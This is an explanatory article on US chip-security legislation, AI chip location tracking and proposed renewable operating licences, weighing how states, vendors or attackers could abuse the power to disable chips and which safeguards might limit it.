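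By the end of August 2025, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga had drafted a version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), that left out the study of changing how smuggled chips function. He also added a clause saying that nothing in the measure should be read as requiring mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". His later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June 2026, also contains the clause.

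| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What exporters must provide | Chips fitted with location verification | A way to verify location, which may be an inspection | A way to verify whether chips have been diverted, as far as Commerce's own study recommends |
| Stronger measures later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce identifies any | Commerce may require them |
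| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to change how smuggled chips function | No kill switch or geofencing required | No kill switch or geofencing required |

The clause prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require kill switches, but it does not ban them. The Action Fund therefore goes too far in claiming that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The June version also leaves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers intact, and the amendment does not settle whether those powers would let the department demand a lock.

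The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The committee's version could require on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office expects the work to require ten more full-time staff at the Commerce Department and to cost $12 million by 2031.

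The language became weaker again between March and June. The committee's version required exporters to be able to verify diversion "to the maximum extent practicable" (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June amendment replaced this phrase with a reference to the department's own recommendations. The committee had also required a rule making companies report any chips they could not account for, but under the June text the rule "may include" such a requirement. The June text would also let the department waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

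Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two practical criticisms. The inspections are only "periodic", and unless they are random or at short notice, an owner can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The deadlines are also long. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so if the Act became law in December 2026, the mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

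A more basic limitation for an AI regulator is that the June version does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, where a great deal of AI training happens. It could help find smuggled chips but would not help limit what American companies do with their own chips.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Rehman expected the defence bill's final text in December.

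Another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), from Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast, deals with permits to export advanced chips to countries of concern, not licences to run them.

### What the industry says it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course the company could track its chips. He said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

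Foster's account alone would be weak evidence, because he is a cosponsor of the bill and is describing private conversations, but other evidence also suggests that tracking is feasible. In 2025 two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracked the AI chips in its data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100, and quotes Nvidia as calling location-checking software "technically feasible to develop".

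The trade associations' stronger argument is that someone should validate the technology in a worldwide deployment before it becomes compulsory. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations also oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. The complaint is fair, but a prototype on a few chips cannot show how often the system would wrongly flag a lawful chip. If the system checked a million exported chips and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, the ten extra staff in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would have 10,000 false leads, or 1,000 each. Companies could clear up many of these themselves, and a phased introduction would show how serious the problem was.

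False alarms would do much more harm if the same location check controlled a chip's licence. In a tracking scheme, a network fault that delays a chip's replies wastes an investigator's time, but if the chip must prove its location to keep running, the same fault stops a lawful owner's work. Nvidia's reported confidence about tracking is therefore not evidence that it could safely operate a licensing scheme. The company publicly rejected kill switches in 2025.

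In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips are in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Customers use it to monitor their own equipment, and a smuggler has no reason to cooperate. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he had not asked why the company was not voluntarily adopting tracking tools to prevent smuggling.

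Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, when it said it would tighten the safeguards on its exports, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026). Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In May 2025 Huang had told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators from both parties questioning him about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Scott, who chairs the committee, asked in his opening statement whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

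### A licence to operate

Foster still supports disabling chips. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. According to Newsroom America, the licence would be verified before a chip could connect. The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out.

Whether the new bill would produce expiring chips depends on details that he has not announced. If a chip is checked only when it joins a network, a smuggler could avoid the check by keeping the chip offline. If it is checked only once, when it first starts, it could later change hands and keep working. To have the same effect as offline licensing, the law would have to require a licence that expires and a chip that stops working without a new one. It would also have to say who issues the licences and whether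 the rule covers chips in the United States. The American "kill switch" bill of July 2026 would not set these requirements, because it covers large AI models, not the chips they run on.

### Treaties that rely on expiring chips

Researchers have also proposed expiring licences for international agreements. The 2025 "pause button" paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describes an authority that could pause AI development by no longer renewing chips' licences. With 30-day licences, every chip would stop within a month unless someone had stockpiled licences. The hardware could be relatively simple because it would not need to detect what the chips were computing. But a complete pause would also stop harmless work, so governments would probably hesitate to use it.

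Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to allow more selective rules. For instance, a treaty could ban training runs above a certain size and let everything else continue. The hardware requirements would be much greater, because the system would need a second processor to measure each chip's work and a sealed enclosure that could withstand tampering by a state. Today's best enclosures probably could not withstand this.

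Both schemes need governments to agree on who controls the keys. If five governments each held a key and a licence needed any three signatures, three governments could stop every chip by refusing to sign, but two could not. Requiring all five signatures would let any one government stop everyone's chips, while requiring only one would let a government breaking the agreement keep licensing its own.

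Governments have shown some interest in the underlying technology. The US Commerce Department asked for ideas on hardware limits in 2023, and the US military has supported a prototype that pairs a GPU with a security component. Neither effort gives other countries any control over American chips. The $4.1 million announced in 2024 for flexible guarantees came through a private fund.

Any of these agreements would also need a record of where the chips are. The June amendment would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips, including their location and current user. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a treaty later. Even then, it would omit chips that stayed in the United States and those that Huawei makes and sells in China.

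## How could states, vendors or thieves abuse the power to disable chips?

Whoever signs a chip's licences can stop the chip by not renewing them, and may do so for reasons unrelated to smuggling or AI safety. A government could pressure another country or a critic at home. A manufacturer could push customers into buying newer chips, and a saboteur could try to stop many data centres at once. No accelerator now on sale is publicly known to need a renewable licence, so there is no record of such abuse. But China has already accused Nvidia of selling chips that could be turned off remotely.

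### China's accusation and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator wanted Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged security risks and provide supporting documents, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried in China Daily (2025). The regulator said that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature.

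The point about the lawmakers was correct, since the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. The point about the experts was weaker, because a company that knows how to build a remote switch may not have put one in a particular chip.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* gives a longer response, addressed to Washington as much as Beijing. In it, Nvidia says that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company calls a built-in switch a gift to hackers and a permanent flaw that the user cannot control, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also warns that such switches would damage trust in American technology.

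Even a buyer who believes all of this has to trust what Nvidia will do in the future. The H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and Petrie's 2024 proposal relies on this feature to add a licence check to chips sold without one. The owner would have to install the update, but Nvidia decides what goes into it, and the US government can give Nvidia orders.

It is unclear how much the suspicion affected sales. In September 2025 the same regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Reuters' *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* describes the order as stronger than earlier official guidance about the H20. The order did not cover everything Nvidia sold. The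 Financial Times, which broke the story, first wrote that it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips but later removed the word, according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

Security was only one possible motive. Days earlier, Chinese officials had found that Nvidia had broken the country's antitrust law, and Beijing was promoting chips from Huawei and Cambricon (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*). According to Reuters, some large Chinese firms had not wanted the RTX Pro 6000D anyway.

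Chinese companies also went on buying from Nvidia, which shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data-centre products to China in a single quarter of 2026. Nvidia itself then stopped the Hopper shipments, and its interim chief executive announced the halt in November, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). The episode shows that a rival government will use the possibility of a remote switch as a reason to distrust American chips, but not that this suspicion alone stops people from buying them.

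### Pressure from states

The United States can already put pressure on other countries by refusing to let them buy more chips. The rules of November 2026 added permit requirements for certain chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, none of which is an American adversary. But an export ban leaves the buyer with the chips it already has. Chen Jing, an analyst at a Chinese research institute, told the Global Times that existing H20 and H200 chips could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another six to 12 months. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in playing down American pressure, so the real figure may be lower.

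A renewable licence would remove most of that reserve, because a government could stop every compliant chip in a country within one licence period. The threat would also be easy to make and withdraw, so a government could use it in disputes unrelated to AI, such as those over tariffs.

Close allies might be more exposed than rivals. China has Huawei, and its government has been telling companies to prepare for a break with American suppliers. An ally that trusted the United States would have had less reason to pay for a second supplier, and its companies would have no vote in American elections and perhaps no standing in American courts. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that tracking chips would make the United States a more dependable supplier, because officials could then relax broad restrictions that support China's portrayal of the United States as an unreliable partner. That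 argument works for tracking, which leaves the chip running, but a licence that Washington could decline to renew would support China's portrayal more than any export ban has.

Some designers want states to have this power over one another. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe a "mutual veto", in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. They do not expect anyone to use it regularly. It is meant to give countries that are behind in AI some leverage to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology. Withholding licences could be coercion or legitimate bargaining, depending on what the parties agreed beforehand and whether each could do it to the other. If the United States alone signed the licences, other countries would have no such leverage over it.

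A government could use licences against its critics at home, because each licence is tied to a particular chip. It could renew the licences of its supporters' chips and refuse those of a company whose chatbot criticized the president, or of a university that sheltered dissidents. A rule that applied to every chip would be harder to use this way, because it would affect everyone else too. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that requiring a licence from the local government would give that government substantially more power over individual users.

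The government might not have to refuse to renew a licence, because it could keep asking for more documents until the current one ran out. Normally, a government that wants to close a business has to find a legal ground and then act on it. This can be slow, as shown by the earlier finding that US officials could not lawfully and quickly cut the power to a runaway AI system. A licence reverses the burden, since the owner needs a new decision every month to stay open.

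Winning in court might not undo the harm, and many owners would give in before a ruling because idle chips are expensive. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each and should last five years. That works out to about $164,000 a day. If the owner won an appeal 90 days after the licences ran out, the idle chips would already have cost about $15 million, not counting lost customers.

Aarne and Petrie reply that governments will not adopt such a system unless they are convinced that AI is about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that convinced governments would impose some form of control anyway. Flexible guarantees could then be more private and more international than the alternatives. This is a reasonable defence of a treaty made in an emergency, but a poor one of locks that a government installs earlier to catch smugglers, or of the dormant locks that CNAS suggested putting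 in chips ahead of time. A later government could use those locks for other purposes without having to convince anyone that AI was dangerous.

### What a vendor could gain

A lock would give chipmakers several opportunities for abuse, even if a government had asked for the lock. Most directly, they could shorten the life of old chips. The CNAS design blocks a chip whose firmware is out of date, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip might need new firmware every three months. There is a good security reason for this, but a manufacturer could retire a whole model by ending its updates. A company that keeps 12,000 chips running and replaces them after six years buys 2,000 a year. If the manufacturer ended support after four years, the company would have to buy 3,000 a year. At $30,000 each, the extra 1,000 chips would cost $30 million annually.

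**Resale** would also need the licence issuer's cooperation. If the manufacturer checked who owned each chip before renewing its licence, it could refuse to renew the licence for a second owner, or charge a fee to do so. The researchers who tested second-hand V100s could not have done so if the manufacturer had refused to renew the chips' licences.

A sealed enclosure makes repair even harder, because the sensors cannot distinguish an independent technician from an attacker. Only firms that the manufacturer or the authority trusted could open it. An owner could also be locked in to one supplier if the guarantee processors exchanged data only with approved chips and the manufacturer left competitors' chips off the list.

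Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, is the nearest existing example of a vendor changing the terms for its customers, though it cannot turn anything off. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that Nvidia said at launch that the software had no kill switch. Nvidia's own headline called it "opt-in". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would make the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Its records help customers show US export officials where their chips are.

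In this case Nvidia set the condition, foreign cloud companies have to meet it, and the US government gets much of the benefit. The companies can object by buying elsewhere, but few alternatives match Nvidia's chips. The change may well be justified, since it came while Congress was investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Still, the software went from optional to compulsory for these customers in under a year, without a new law requiring it. Customers who accepted chips with an inactive lock would have to consider how soon it might be activated.

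Competition might restrain a vendor that abused its position. Chen told the Global Times that once Chinese developers have adapted their software to domestic chips, they will depend less on Nvidia's software. But an owner whose licences expire this month can't change suppliers in time.

A vendor's managers could also come under outside influence. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee planned to ask whether an alleged Chinese spy had swayed Nvidia's decisions about which companies to sell to. The allegation is unproven. But if a vendor also issued licences, anyone with that kind of influence could affect chips already in use as well as future sales.

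### Thieves and saboteurs

An attacker could abuse a licensing scheme without breaking into any chips. The keys and services that support the scheme would be more attractive targets, and each would let the attacker do something different.

| What the attacker controls | What this would allow | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The key that signs licences | Licences for smuggled or banned chips | The forged licences work only on chips that trust that key |
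| The key that signs firmware | New rules for the chip, including a refusal to run | Owners have to install the firmware |
| The service that issues licences | No renewals, for everyone or for chosen owners | Licences already loaded keep working until they run out |
| The servers that check locations | No confirmation that a chip is where it should be | This stops a chip only if it needs the confirmation to run |

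A stolen licence key is mainly useful for keeping chips running, because the thief could sell licences to smugglers. Once the authority discovered the theft and replaced the key, lawful owners whose chips could not accept the new key would suffer.

The firmware key is more dangerous to lawful owners, because a thief could use it to sign an update that stopped their chips. Careful owners might delay installing a suspicious update. But if the chips required new firmware every three months, owners could delay only until the deadline, and the manufacturer would have to supply a trustworthy replacement before then. A state could also disable chips without the key by altering the code before the manufacturer signed it, and Rohlf expects states to try to gain access to that code.

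Nvidia's warning that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers" is partly right. The firmware key already exists, and its theft would be a disaster even without licences. Licensing would add a second key worth stealing and a service worth attacking, and it would make every chip stop when permission does not arrive.

A saboteur who blocked the licence service would stop chips only as their licences expired. If 30-day licences expired evenly through the month and owners renewed at the last moment, each day of blocked renewals would stop about 3 per cent of the chips, and ten days would stop a third. If most licences expired on the first of the month, a well-timed attack could stop nearly all the chips at once. Longer licences would reduce the damage from such an attack or from an accidental outage.

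The damage could spread widely because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Some of that computing power runs on their own chips, so compromising one licensing authority might not affect all of it. But if several manufacturers used the same authority, a criminal able to block license renewals for those five companies could demand a very large ransom.

### The Clipper chip

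Nvidia compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency project that began in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but used key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the decryption key, so that law enforcement could read the messages. Nvidia says that researchers found basic flaws that could have let attackers tamper with the system, that the stored keys created a central weakness, and that the mere existence of government access made users trust the product less.

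The Action Fund rejects the comparison for three reasons. A location check could come in a software update, while Clipper needed new hardware. The check would reveal only roughly where a chip is, but Clipper was built to read private messages. And companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only if they found that someone had diverted chips, whereas Clipper was a classified programme with secret algorithms.

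These are good answers about location checks, but the Action Fund is defending a bill that does not require chips to disable themselves. Only the second answer applies well to licensing. A chip can check a licence without revealing anything about its owner's data, so a stolen licence key exposes no secrets. The first answer does not hold for any lock built into the chip's circuits or enclosure. The third depends on who runs the scheme, and in most licensing proposals a government or a group of governments would have the final say.

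The Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's post to show that a location check would not be a backdoor, but it leaves out the word "optional". Nvidia wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". A check that the law requires is not optional, and Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for many of Nvidia's foreign customers.

Abuse of chip licences would do a different kind of harm from abuse of Clipper's escrowed keys. Someone misusing Clipper's keys could have read messages without the victim ever knowing, and nobody can make a message secret again. An owner wrongly refused a licence knows as soon as the chip stops, can complain publicly, and can use the chip again once a new licence arrives. But refusing a company's licences might force it to close, which reading its messages would not do.

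Nvidia's comparison with Clipper is therefore misleading about privacy, but it is accurate about power, because users of both systems depend on whoever holds a small number of keys, and that holder may be careless, dishonest or under orders. Clipper's flaws are also a reason for designers to let outsiders study a lock before anyone has to use it.

### Safeguards against abuse

Researchers have suggested several ways to limit the key holder's power. Each one deals with some abuses and leaves others.

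| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several governments | One government acting alone | Governments acting together, or one blocking a needed change |
| Separate keys for each batch of chips | One theft affecting every chip | Abuse by the authority that lawfully holds all the keys |
| Legal limits on refusal | Open discrimination against an owner | Delay, and foreign owners without access to the courts |
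| A minimum of computing that is always allowed | A complete shutdown of small users | Pressure on large ones |
| Slowing chips instead of destroying them | Permanent loss | Temporary loss, as often as the authority likes |
| Published designs and sample checks | Many hidden flaws | Changes made to a few chips, or too subtle to find |

#### Who has to sign

The most developed safeguard is to require approval from several governments, but its effect depends on how many have to sign. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of them, so that a chip would stop only if they all refused.

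Suppose three governments each have an independent 5 per cent chance of unfairly refusing to license a particular owner's chips in a given year. If all three must sign, the owner has about a 14 per cent chance of losing its licence. If two signatures are enough, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent, and if one is enough, to about one in 8,000. But requiring fewer signatures makes it more likely that a chip that ought to stop will keep running. If each government has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly licensing such a chip, and one signature is enough, the chip has a 14 per cent chance of staying on. No number of signatures minimises both risks, but requiring two of the three keeps each at about 0.7 per cent.

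In practice, governments do not decide independently. Three members of one alliance might all refuse to sign, so needing only one of their signatures would do little to reassure a Chinese owner. The safeguard protects an owner only if at least one signatory would sign even if the others refused.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, all the approving states must sign new firmware to change the rules, which makes it hard for any of them to slip in a rule that serves its own interests. Each firmware version expires after a few months, so everyone has to keep up to date. If the states can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one, which stops a single government from shutting down the system by refusing to sign.

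A dishonest state could still use its veto to protect an advantage. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state might secretly find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then block the update that would fix it, leaving everyone else's chips restricted. They warn that this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states. An agreement that only verified what chips were doing would avoid the problem, because it would give nobody the power to disable them.

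Governments could also cheat by granting licences in secret. A licence proves that it was issued, but proving that none was issued is technically harder, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes. During an international pause, a state would need such proof to show that it was not keeping some of its own chips running.

#### Limits on refusal

Aarne and Petrie propose that states commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and that they write protections into national laws or even constitutions. This would give a domestic owner grounds to sue. To keep the owner from going bankrupt before a judge ruled, a law could require the authority to keep renewing its licences until then. But smugglers and companies running dangerous AI systems would ask for the same delay. Courts could handle most disputes over ordinary renewals this way, but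 they could hardly handle an emergency.

The chip itself could enforce part of the limit. A flexible-guarantee chip would always permit a basic set of actions, called the "baseline ruleset", which its designers compare to a bill of rights. The ruleset might permit anything on a cluster too small to be dangerous, provided that its outside connection was too slow for it to join a bigger one. It might also permit jobs that the authorities had once approved as safe, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place, and the authorities could not withdraw that approval.

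This would protect a small research group, or a clinic using an approved model, from political pressure, but not a large company that wanted to train a new model. The baseline would also be hard to repair, because it would give users little assurance if the authority could change it. Any loophole that someone found would stay open for as long as the chips lasted.

A similar approach can make location restrictions harder to abuse. A chip could contact the checking server without identifying itself, so the server's owner could shut down a region but not a chosen customer. The owner could get around this by responding only to chips that sent identification.

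#### Slowing or destroying

Slowing expired chips to 1 per cent of their normal speed would do little to prevent coercion, because a data centre that slow would lose most of its customers.

Destroying chips would make any abuse or mistake permanent. A court could order a government to issue a licence, but a licence would not restore a destroyed chip. A stolen key, a forged command or a clerical error would do the same damage as a justified decision. For this reason, the flexible-guarantee design does not let remote commands trigger its destructive response, although someone inside the building could still trigger it by tampering with the enclosure.

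Reversible locks limit the harm from each lockout, but they may also make lockouts more frequent. A government that destroyed an ally's chips would make an enemy and could no longer threaten to disable them, so it would probably hesitate. With a reversible lock, it could disable the chips for a week as a warning, unlock them when the ally gave way, and do it again the next year.

### Can a buyer be sure there is no hidden switch?

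These safeguards all apply to a lock that everyone knows about, but China's regulator was worried about a secret one. Nvidia could not have proved with any document that its chips had no hidden switch, because a company that had hidden one would issue the same denial.

Publishing the design would help rival states accept the lock, and Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from open projects such as OpenTitan, a root of trust whose design anyone can examine. But they argue that publication is not enough. Commentators have long speculated that the National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though outsiders could read both. Aarne and Petrie want suspicious states to design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice in writing, so that any choice nobody could justify would stand out. They think reviewers can check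 firmware and the logic of a small processor fairly well after the fact. They are less confident about enclosures, because physical security is a less mature science than cryptography.

The buyer then has to find out whether the finished chip matches the published design. A hidden switch the size of one of Petrie's security blocks, at 40,000 transistors, would make up one two-millionth of an H100's transistors. If every chip had the switch, inspectors would need to examine only one, but they would still have to find the switch in it. If the manufacturer had altered only one buyer's chips, say 50 out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 would have an 86 per cent chance of containing no altered chips. That buyer would do better to test chips from its own delivery.

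Aarne and Petrie suggest that states that cannot cooperate could instead use two security processors, one made by each bloc. Everything would pass through both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. They estimate that this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. The design would stop either side from secretly letting a forbidden computation through, but it would not prevent a hidden off-switch, because either processor could lock the chip by giving a wrong answer.

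They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a motive to make the enclosures strong. They reject this arrangement for the processor that checks licences, because the bloc that built it could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the other's chips.

Owners can guard against a hidden switch that waits for a remote signal, without having to trust the manufacturer, by keeping the signal from reaching the chip. A Chinese company that feared a remote shutdown could run its H20s in a data centre cut off from outside networks, though a timer hidden in the chip would still work there. A licensing scheme would defeat this defence, because an isolated chip would stop when its licence ran out unless its owner got another one from the authority.
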